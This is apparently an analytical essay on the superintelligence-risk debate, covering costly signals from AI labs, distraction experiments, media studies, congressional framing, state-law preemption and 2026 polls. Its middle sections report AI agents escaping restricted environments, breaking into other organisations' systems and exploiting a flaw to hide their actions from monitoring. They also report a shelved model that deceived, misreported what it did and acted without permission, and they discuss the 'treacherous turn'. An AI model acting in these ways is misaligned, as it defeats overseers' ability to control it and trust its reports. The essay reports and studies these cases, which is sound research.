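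Out of 1,000 such laboratories, 300 would have seen the evidence, and 270 of them would warn. Of the 700 that had not seen it, 420 would also warn. An observer who hears a warning should therefore put the chance that the laboratory has seen the evidence at 270 out of 690, or about 39 per cent. The warning raises the chance by only nine percentage points because laboratories that had not seen the evidence would often warn too.

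Shelving a finished product is different because it costs money. If laboratories that have seen evidence of danger would shelve a product with probability 0.3, and those that haven't would do so with probability 0.05, then 90 of the 300 that have seen it would shelve a product, and so would 35 of the 700 that haven't. The chance that a laboratory has seen the evidence, given that it shelved its product, therefore rises to 90 out of 125, or 72 per cent. Most laboratories that had seen danger would still release the product, but shelving it would be good evidence that a laboratory had seen danger.

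| What the laboratory does | Probability if it has seen serious danger | Probability if it has not | Observer's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warns, and would have warned anyway** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 30% |
| **Warns, with some motive to exaggerate** | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39% |
| **Shelves a product at real cost** | 0.3 | 0.05 | 72% |
| **Shelves a product that also had commercial faults** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 39% |

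A motive to exaggerate raises the second probability. If that reaches 0.9, the warning is no longer evidence, and the observer's estimate returns to 30 per cent rather than falling to zero. The same happened to the person with the jammed thermometer. Someone who says the danger is a hoax because the companies profit from it needs separate evidence to bring the estimate below 30 per cent.

By the same arithmetic, a company's reassurance can be weak evidence. If a company would call its product safe with probability 0.95 when it is safe and 0.8 when it is dangerous, hearing it do so lowers a 30 per cent estimate of danger only to about 27 per cent. People in AI policy also have social reasons for what they say. A contributor to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* describes colleagues who apologise in case they sound like sceptics, and thinks the apology gives them credibility.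 Where people have such incentives, their agreement about the danger is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Pauses, a shelved model and a share sale

OpenAI has done several things in 2026 that were to its own disadvantage. On 25 September it announced that it had paused training of its latest models and would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counts this as OpenAI's second halt in three months, the first having followed the Hugging Face incident.

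OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet, and any company would want to fix that before continuing. Lawmakers were also pressing for a slowdown, and the announcement came within hours of embarrassing news about agents on government websites. These explanations make the pause rather weak evidence of a greater danger known to OpenAI but not the public. But counting back 11 days gives a start date of 20 September, so the pause seems to have begun several days before anyone outside the company heard of it, which makes it harder to dismiss as publicity.

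OpenAI's findings during the pause are better evidence than the pause itself. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, and its maintainers have since published a record of it, so outsiders can check it whatever they think of OpenAI's motives. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports findings by the evaluators METR and Redwood Research, including a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

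Anthropic similarly halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Its models, too, had broken into other organisations' systems, so its lawyers might have recommended these measures even if nobody at the company feared anything worse.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra looks closest to the costly act in the example. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but cancelled the release on 28 September, shortly before its developer conference. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai,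 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

But those faults also matter commercially, because few businesses want to pay for an agent that does things they haven't authorised and then misreports them. A company that had told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents also had good reason to fear lawsuits over another incident.

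The delay was also modest. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so customers waited two to seven weeks longer than planned. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was meanwhile raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If these considerations raise the probability of shelving a model that poses no serious danger from 0.05 to 0.2, the decision is no stronger evidence of danger than an ordinary warning. Raising it only to 0.1 would put the probability of serious danger at 56 per cent. Reasonable people can differ within that range, but few should keep their estimate at 72 per cent.

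A company that wants to look careful has a reason both to issue the warnings and to do the shelving, so an observer also shouldn't treat them as independent evidence. If they were independent, together they would raise the probability from 30 per cent to about 79 per cent.

Anthropic's share sale is harder to interpret. The company raised $81.3 billion in November, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, after telling investors in an official filing that its models could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Common Dreams' *Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding the Bag'* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted the phrase in a letter to Amodei. False statements in such a filing can bring heavy penalties, so the warning carries more weight than a podcast remark. But companies list every risk they can think of, because investors may sue over one they omit.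 So Anthropic might have included the warning even if its executives thought the risk was tiny.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists and technologists published a statement attacking the company. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) quotes their complaint that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. They also criticise Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, both supporters and opponents of faster AI development backed the campaign.

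Wilcox and the Center for AI Safety can agree that Anthropic is hypocritical and still draw opposite conclusions. Wilcox thinks the company builds what it warns against because the warnings are a tool for gaining power. The Center takes the danger seriously and thinks the company is reckless. Showing that Anthropic is hypocritical doesn't settle which of them is right. A doctor who smokes sets a bad example, but tobacco causes cancer whether or not she smokes.

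### Claims that could turn out false

It is better to ask each camp what it would accept as proof that it was wrong. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), Baum's companion paper, separates claims that are already clearly false from claims that nobody can settle yet. Pinker had written that, as far as he knew, there were no projects to build an artificial general intelligence. This was false whatever his motives, because the survey had found 45, including one at his own university. Most of the important claims are still unsettled, but some could be shown to be false.

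| Camp | A claim that could fail | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Accelerationists** | Competing AIs will keep one another in check | AIs from rival companies repeatedly help one another to evade their owners |
| **Advocates of restraint** | Safety methods that work on weak models will fail on much stronger ones | Over several generations, stronger models deceive less and inspectors find no hidden aims |
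| **Ideology critics** | Companies promote superintelligence because it pays | Companies stand by the forecast for years at serious cost |
| **Normal-technology view** | Ordinary security methods can keep AI under control | Agents keep escaping from companies that apply those methods well |
| **AI populists** | AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years | Employment holds up until the mid-2030s |

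None of these tests gives a clear-cut result. Sanders used the word "could" in his job forecast, which makes it harder to prove wrong, and defenders of ordinary security methods can always blame a failure on a company applying them badly. GPT-6.1 Astra deceived more than its predecessor, which supports the advocates of restraint, but a single comparison doesn't establish a trend.

Flat denials and open-ended predictions are the hardest to test. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport claims that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI. Either company could prove him wrong by creating it, but that would be too late for anyone who had relied on him. No number of years without superintelligence can refute someone who says it will arrive eventually. Both sides could make their claims easier to test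 by naming something they expect to see, or not to see, in the next few years.

Baum's companion paper describes a disagreement that researchers can investigate sooner. In Bostrom's "treacherous turn", an AI learns to deceive people before they notice that it is unsafe. Ben Goertzel expects the reverse, a "sordid stumble" in which an AI reveals its aims while it is still too clumsy to hide them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face gave themselves away, which favours Goertzel, but people can count only the agents they catch. Evaluators could avoid this problem by planting hidden aims in test models of increasing ability and recording how often inspectors find them without being told which models have them. If the inspectors' success rate fell steadily as the models improved, that would be evidence for Bostrom's view that didn't depend on trusting any company.

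## How the framing of superintelligence affects public deliberation

In June 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* recounts that they called this talk fearmongering and wanted serious discussion of actual risks instead. They objected to the prediction's effect on politics, and they could be right about that even if the prediction is true.

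The complaint about talk of superintelligence combines three possible effects. Such talk might change which harms people discuss, whom officials and journalists treat as experts, and which policies seem possible. These effects can occur separately. For example, a parliament could spend as much time as ever on biased algorithms but invite only company executives to talk about them.

### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

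*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) sets out the distraction argument in steps. According to the argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet.

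For each step, they ask whether the effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They think ChatGPT explains the rise in investment better than fear does. They point out that tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

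Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check his argument. The argument's main weakness is that present harms might have received even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction. An experiment can test this by comparing people who have just read about extinction with similar people who haven't.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 in the United States. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced for gender and ideology. The researchers registered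 69 hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

One group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short opening text. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the writing style would not vary between groups.

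Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter. Headlines about extinction raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate risks. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as meaningful.

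| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Change after headlines about extinction | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability (1 to 5)** | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| **Capability (1 to 5)** | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| **Capability (1 to 10)** | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| **Likelihood (1 to 10)** | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| **Likelihood (1 to 10)** | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| **Impact (1 to 10)** | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
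| **Impact (1 to 10)** | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven ratings rose, though only one rise was statistically clear. The seventh, the rating of impact in Study 2, fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A fall would be expected if the distraction argument were correct, but it didn't recur in Study 3, which was larger. The published figures for Study 3 imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

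This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop worrying about bias or lost jobs, but it is weaker evidence about politics. A person can rate two dangers highly, but a parliamentary committee that spends an hour on one can't spend that hour on the other. Foundation budgets and newspaper front pages have similar limits. Participants in Studies 1 and 2 also ranked outcomes, which forces a choice, but the published test of the distraction argument uses the ratings.

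The participants also answered right after reading, and by 2024 they had lived through a year of news about extinction. The experiments measure the effect of five more headlines, while the critics worry about the effect of years of coverage. Hoes was fairly cautious in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

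### Newspapers and legislatures

To test displacement directly, researchers would need to follow the same newspapers or committees for years and see whether they paid less attention to present harms whenever they paid more to extinction. Little research has come close to doing this. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that few scholars have studied public discussion of AI on a large scale, partly because the subject became prominent only recently.

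*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), a small Swedish study, tracks the debate over time through newspaper opinion articles published from 2000 to October 2023. Of 318 articles that mentioned AI, 74 were mainly about it. Three readers judged that 31 of these centred on short-term risks, 11 on long-term or existential risks, and 32 on no risk at all. After the release of ChatGPT, articles about each kind of risk became more common, but those about short-term risks increased more. This counts against the idea that discussion of extinction was crowding out present harms in Sweden. However, only 11 articles were about long-term risks, and opinion pages may differ from news coverage.

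Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, examined far more articles but pooled them over time. They used the language model GPT-4o to find and classify harms in English-language news from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and identified 12,385 articles describing at least one harm. In the United States, 37.3 per cent of these covered social, economic or environmental harms, 31.1 per cent covered malicious use, and only 20 per cent covered safety failures and limitations of AI systems, a category that also includes ordinary malfunctions. Existential risk therefore can't have dominated this coverage. However, the sample excludes paywalled articles, and pooled figures can't show whether coverage of one subject displaced coverage of another.

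The categories also hide political disagreements, because two newspapers can give the same harm equal space and favour opposite laws. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1 per cent of articles from right-wing American outlets and 24.9 per cent from left-wing ones. But the right-wing outlets complained of chatbots biased against conservatives, while the left-wing ones complained of mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour.

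Politicians disagree about whether the immediate or catastrophic risks of AI need more attention. Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The American congressman Brad Sherman thinks catastrophic risk is neglected. In his office's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, he writes that companies do little safety research, and that what they do concerns "short term and relatively moderate harms" such as risks to privacy.

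The strongest example of displacement is probably the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. Work on those harms still attracted funding that month, when ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for it.

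Whether discussion of extinction displaces other AI subjects depends partly on whether the total attention given to AI is fixed. Suppose a committee holds 20 hearings a year on AI and gives five of them to extinction. Other subjects lose five hearings if the committee would have held 20 anyway, but gain five if fear of extinction persuaded it to hold 20 instead of 10. There is some evidence that the total changes. According to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, Congress paid little attention to AI for a long time after a series of closed Senate briefings, until Anthropic announced a model that it considered too dangerous to release. After test models at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations, House members sent the Speaker a letter, published by Rep. Casar's office, asking for open hearings with the heads of both companies.

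When lawmakers meet to discuss AI, they seem to consider several dangers at once. At a House round table described by Newsday, one member worried about government workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another worried about AI-generated pornography, and the group also discussed existential fears.

Campaigners who fear extinction have their own reasons to talk about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. It also argues that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, a claim the researchers checked by testing messages on 1,063 people. If campaigners take this advice, their fear of extinction will lead to more discussion of present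 harms. The critics might not welcome that, because the campaigners would still choose which harms to mention and what to ask for.

### Who counts as an expert

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody knows it the way a bridge engineer knows bridges. The Swedish study gives an idea of who comments in the absence of such experts. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles, and politicians wrote 14. Computer scientists wrote or co-wrote 15. None of the articles by politicians or computer scientists centred on long-term risk. The warnings about long-term risk came mostly from mathematicians, economists and philosophers, and one mathematician wrote four of them.

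The people closest to the technology may have seemed the least worried only because of who writes for Swedish newspapers. Elsewhere, the best-known people to warn of extinction include the computer scientists Hinton, Bengio and Russell. Bruinsma and colleagues were more interested in the politicians' silence, because parties have traditionally led Swedish opinion on technical subjects.

In the United States, company executives made up a larger share of the speakers. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants but elsewhere gives the number of witnesses as 21, so the industry's share was between 48 and 63 per cent. Industry also dominated the panel at a later Senate hearing, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches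 AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat*. That title suggests that executives are invited to speak even when they don't warn of extinction.

Leach found that claims lost their qualifications as they passed from witnesses to senators. Altman told the subcommittee that AI might one day help to cure cancer and slow climate change, but that current systems couldn't yet do so. At the next hearing the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Russell, who has long warned about losing control of AI, estimated that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. His figure depended on success, and he called it a magnet pulling people forward, but a senator who remembered only the number would have a reason to hurry AI development.

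Leach selected representative passages by reading the transcripts herself. This method can show that senators repeated such claims, but not how often, or whether they would have believed something else if they had heard from different witnesses.

### Which policies seem possible

Leach also found witnesses and senators describing AI as unstoppable. An executive from the chip company Nvidia said that the genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal compared AI to a gold rush and said of proposals for a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Bengio and Russell, who both testified in the series of hearings, had signed the letter asking for a pause.

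Leach thinks this sense of inevitability kept senators from considering laws to slow development or limit the companies' power. That overstates the case for Blumenthal, who proposed with the Republican Josh Hawley in September 2023 that companies should need a licence to develop advanced models. Leach also sees a contradiction in calling AI unstoppable while warning that regulation would stall it. The two claims are compatible if regulation would stall AI in the United States but not elsewhere, as people who cite competition with China believe.

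People who dismiss the danger can also narrow the choice of policies. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reports that the IBM executive Christina Montgomery told participants at one of Senator Chuck Schumer's AI briefings that she didn't think AI was an existential risk and that the country didn't need a licensing regime. Dismissing the risk makes it easier to reject licensing, although a government might want licences for other reasons.

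Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, look for this narrowing in the camps' own writing. They use the concept of a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared picture of a desirable or feared future that guides how a society develops and regulates a technology. They compare one manifesto-like text from each of three camps on four dimensions. The texts are MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and the *Research Philosophy* of DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded.

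| | MIRI (2025) | Andreessen (2023) | DAIR (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vision of the future** | Extinction, unless governments halt or strictly control AI | Growing abundance, perhaps spreading to the stars | Technology that serves marginalised communities, who may refuse it |
| **Social order** | Laboratories don't take the danger seriously, and everyone stands to lose | Entrepreneurs create progress and regulators obstruct it | Communities help to design research and are paid for their work |
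| **Science and technology** | Machines take over discovery from people | More technology can solve any material problem | Research is political, and sometimes it is better not to build |
| **Human agency** | A short time remains for international action | Free markets bring prosperity if governments stay out of the way | Injustice will persist unless people organise against it |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its author's remedy. "Deterministic" seems the wrong word, since an engineer who expects a dam to burst unless someone opens the sluices is not a fatalist. Oldenburg and Papyshev make a better point about the remedies, which is that each text offers essentially one and treats the alternatives as useless or harmful. But people write manifestos to promote one programme. MacAskill, who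 also fears an AI takeover, favours many partial remedies, and a comparison that included him would have shown more room for compromise.

They also find the same determinism in laws. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into risk categories in advance, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, as if more computing always meant more danger. They recommend watching what systems do in practice and adjusting the rules, which is sensible whichever camp is right.

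The comparison can't show that any of these texts influenced a law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before all three appeared. Biden signed his order two weeks after Andreessen published his manifesto and well before MIRI published its text. Older versions of the same ideas might have had an influence. Oldenburg and Papyshev accept that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved.

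### The lock-in argument

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make the stronger claim that stories of catastrophe are already "creating political lock-in effects". A policy is locked in when earlier choices make it hard to change. Their main example is a September 2023 speech to the European Parliament in which European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the Center for AI Safety's statement about the risk of extinction from AI. They also cite Bengio's appointment in 2024 to chair a working group on the European code of practice for general-purpose AI, and SB 1047, the Californian bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed.

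These examples show that the warning reached people in power, and so influenced attention and authority, but they don't show lock-in. Von der Leyen's speech was not binding. The Union adopted the AI Act the following year, and Oldenburg and Papyshev describe it as a law that focuses on present harms. The Act also includes duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, which the extinction statement may have helped to get in, but these don't replace the rules on present harms. SB 1047 never became law. Trump revoked Biden's order, which included a computing threshold, in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued.

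Bareis and colleagues also write that ties between Peter Thiel, Andreessen and Vice-President Vance helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy. Andreessen considers existential risk one of the slogans of a campaign against technology, so his influence should have had the opposite effect. Bareis and colleagues make this mistake because they treat everyone who expects superintelligence as one group.

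The paper makes the lock-in claim in its introduction, but its research doesn't test it. It reviews 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and finds that many relied on speculative ideas about machine consciousness or growth, and that few discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. This is a fair reason to doubt those papers, but it doesn't show whether parliaments read them or what they did afterwards.

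Lock-in is more plausible where people have spent money. In an earlier study that Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise, Bareis and Christian Katzenbach found that official documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable. They argued that such stories sustain themselves because investors require returns and governments have to fulfil their promises. A president can revoke an order quickly, but a country that has built hundreds of data centres, and whose pension funds own shares in AI companies, will find it much harder to slow AI development. The promise of superintelligence is therefore more likely to cause lock-in than the fear of it.

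### The fight over state laws

The attempt to stop American states from regulating AI is a good test of these arguments because it would have removed options by law. Replacing state rules with a federal one is called preemption.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's large tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws about AI. Senate rules required everything in the bill to affect the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal money for broadband. At the end of June, he and his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on a five-year ban, with exceptions for laws that protect children and performers. Blackburn withdrew from the agreement about a day later, and on 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. There was less opposition to the ban than that total suggests, since Cruz himself voted to remove it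 once it was clear that he had lost.

Supporters tried again that autumn to attach a ban to the annual defence bill, but this also failed. In December Trump signed the executive order that directs the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. The order can't repeal those laws, because only Congress or the courts can override them. It also told the White House to draft a recommendation for a single federal framework that would preempt state laws, as Legis1 reports. Efforts to preempt state laws continued in 2026, when Anthropic backed an industry draft that would have overridden some of them. Such a bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats won both chambers in November, so its supporters will probably have to offer federal safety rules in exchange.

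Both sides have made arguments about the law and arguments about each other.

| | About the law | About the opponents |
|---|---|---|
| **For preemption** | Fifty sets of rules would burden small companies most and slow the country in its race with China | Alarmists and a company seeking regulatory capture are behind the state bills |
| **Against preemption** | Congress has passed few rules to replace the state ones, and ten years is a long time in AI | Big technology companies want to escape all regulation and exploit children |

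Economists could test the arguments about the law by comparing a small company's revenue with what it would spend to comply with several states' laws, and a lawyer could list the protections that would disappear. The arguments about the opponents, like other arguments about motive, are mainly a reason to check who drafted a clause. Some arguments are of both kinds. In his order, Trump complains that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers. He is making a testable claim about a statute, but he is also telling conservatives that their opponents are on the other side of a familiar quarrel about race and sex.

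Superintelligence played a modest part in the 2025 vote. Blackburn was mainly concerned about children, musicians and conservatives, and the state attorneys general were defending the states' powers. The expectation of rapid progress mattered more in the argument about how long the ban should last. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the House bill without noticing the ban, said that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years and that states should remain free to act. Amodei made a similar argument in the *New York Times*. Both used the expectation of rapid progress as a reason to leave states free to regulate AI. Critics of the superintelligence story would predict the opposite, and the race with China, which some people also base on that expectation, was indeed a reason to restrict the states.

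### What people think after deliberating

Opinion polls mostly record what people think before they have heard much about a subject. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose people by lot, give them balanced material and time with experts, and ask them to agree on recommendations. A deliberative poll is similar, but organisers survey the participants before and after discussion instead of asking them to agree.

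The People's Panel on AI brought together 11 people in England during the week of the 2023 AI Safety Summit. After attending events around the summit and questioning experts, they recommended an international body to govern AI that would include citizens as well as governments and companies, help for workers whose jobs change, and a campaign to teach the public about the technology. A panel of 11 can't represent a country, but its recommendations don't fit neatly into either side of the distraction debate, because it wanted both international control, which people who fear extinction also want, and help with problems that have already begun.

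A much larger exercise produced more positive results. In 2023 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held an online deliberative poll on chatbots with 1,545 people in the United States, Germany, Spain and Brazil. Participants tended to think better of AI after their discussions than before, and many accepted fairly human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to one. Meta sells AI and helped choose the subject, which is a reason to check the briefing material for bias.

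Neither exercise was designed to find out whether people would ban superintelligence, and both took place before AI agents had broken into anyone's computers. The question now matters in practice because the Statement on Superintelligence would lift its prohibition only with "strong public buy-in". A deliberative poll is one possible way to measure that buy-in.

It could also test the distraction argument better than headlines can. Organisers could randomly split several hundred people into two groups and give both the same material on jobs, bias, privacy and fraud. One group would also have a session on superintelligence, with speakers for and against, while the other had a session on an unrelated subject. Each group would then divide a fixed budget among the problems, choose which experts to call back for more questions, and list the laws it would consider. If the group that discussed superintelligence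 spent less on present harms, called back mostly company executives or proposed fewer kinds of law, the critics would have much better evidence than they have now.

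## Has the public divided into political camps over AI?

In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted that people would divide into two camps over whether to build superintelligence. "Cosmists" would see building godlike machines as humanity's destiny, and "Terrans" would rather kill the Cosmists than let such machines threaten everyone. He expected the two camps to fight the worst war in history before anyone had built superintelligence, in the second half of the twenty-first century, with weapons that could kill billions.

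In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger warned that arguments about the danger from AI might become "tightly linked with one or more political ideologies". Their example was climate change, where an American's party is a good predictor of their beliefs. They thought a similar link would make discussion of AI worse.

De Garis expected AI to create new political camps, while Critch and Krueger feared that existing camps would take up the subject. Researchers have studied both processes in other issues.

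### Opinions and identities

A voter's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but disagreeing with all her friends can seriously harm her relationships with them. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argued that people therefore tend to reason toward the view that keeps them in good standing with their group. He called this identity-protective cognition.

Kahan and three colleagues tested the idea in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013) by showing about 1,100 Americans a small table of invented results. Some participants saw a table about a skin cream, in which 223 patients who used the cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. Only 75 per cent of the cream's users improved, compared with 84 per cent of the others, though the larger number of users who got better makes the cream look effective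 at a glance. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers usually read the skin-cream table correctly, but they did much better on the handgun table when the right answer suited their politics. As a result, the political divide was widest among the people best able to work out the answer. Later replications have had mixed results on whether skill with numbers makes the bias worse.

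Before the public can divide into political camps over AI, people have to know which view belongs to their side. Republicans have received conflicting cues. Trump calls the danger of AI a hoax, while Steve Bannon has shared a stage with Bernie Sanders to warn about it.

An issue can also create new political identities. In *Divided by the Vote* (2021), Sara Hobolt, Thomas Leeper and James Tilley found that after Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, many people had come to think of themselves as Leavers or Remainers and said that this was important to them. These identities cut across party lines, yet Leavers and Remainers stereotyped and distrusted each other about as much as supporters of rival parties did. The referendum had made voters choose between two answers, and no country has held a similar national vote on AI.

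If Americans had formed identities around AI, researchers should be able to find several things that a simple difference of opinion would not produce:

- People would describe themselves as belonging to a side and say that this mattered to them.
- They would like and trust others on their side, and might mind if a son or daughter married someone from the other.
- Their opinions on separate questions, such as extinction, jobs and data centres, would come as a package.
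- They would give much the same answers from one month to the next.
- They would judge the same proposal differently depending on which side's leader made it.

### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Several American polls from 2026 show how opinions on AI differ by party. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico survey of 2,064 adults that grouped people by their 2024 presidential vote. The other polls grouped them by the party they identify with. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) covers a poll with the Washington Post and the research firm Ipsos. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300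 adults each, and Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares answers with those from 2024.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Politico, in The Blaze** | 13–15 September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| **Politico, in The Blaze** | 13–15 September | AI development should pause to reduce the risks | 58% | 44% | 14 |
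| **AP-NORC, in Labow** | 24–28 September | AI in the US is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| **ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos** | Published 21 October | The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| **Annenberg Public Policy Center** | 16 June–19 July | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| **Annenberg Public Policy Center** | 16 June–19 July | Opposed to new data centres in their own area | 69% | 54% | 15 |
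| **Pew Research Center** | 17–23 February | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 74% | 61% | 13 |

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans on almost every measure. But majorities of both parties think AI is moving too fast and the government has done too little about it, and majorities of both don't want a data centre nearby.

The wording of a question can matter more than the party of the person answering it. In Politico's poll, 17 per cent of all adults thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but the figure rises to 63 per cent if it includes those who saw a "moderate" or "significant" risk. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27 per cent of registered voters considered human extinction from AI likely, and 33 per cent of adults told ABC News that the risk was high. In Quinnipiac University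 Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. A campaigner could therefore truthfully say that either a sixth or nearly three quarters of Americans fear extinction.

Wording also explains part of the variation in the party gaps. Politico offered several degrees of risk, and the left and right matched exactly only on the most extreme one, which 17 per cent of each side chose. A gap of about ten points appears when people who were worried but less certain are included. Adding those who saw a "significant" risk brings the totals to 43 per cent of the left and 34 per cent of the right, and adding "moderate" brings them to 72 and 61 per cent.

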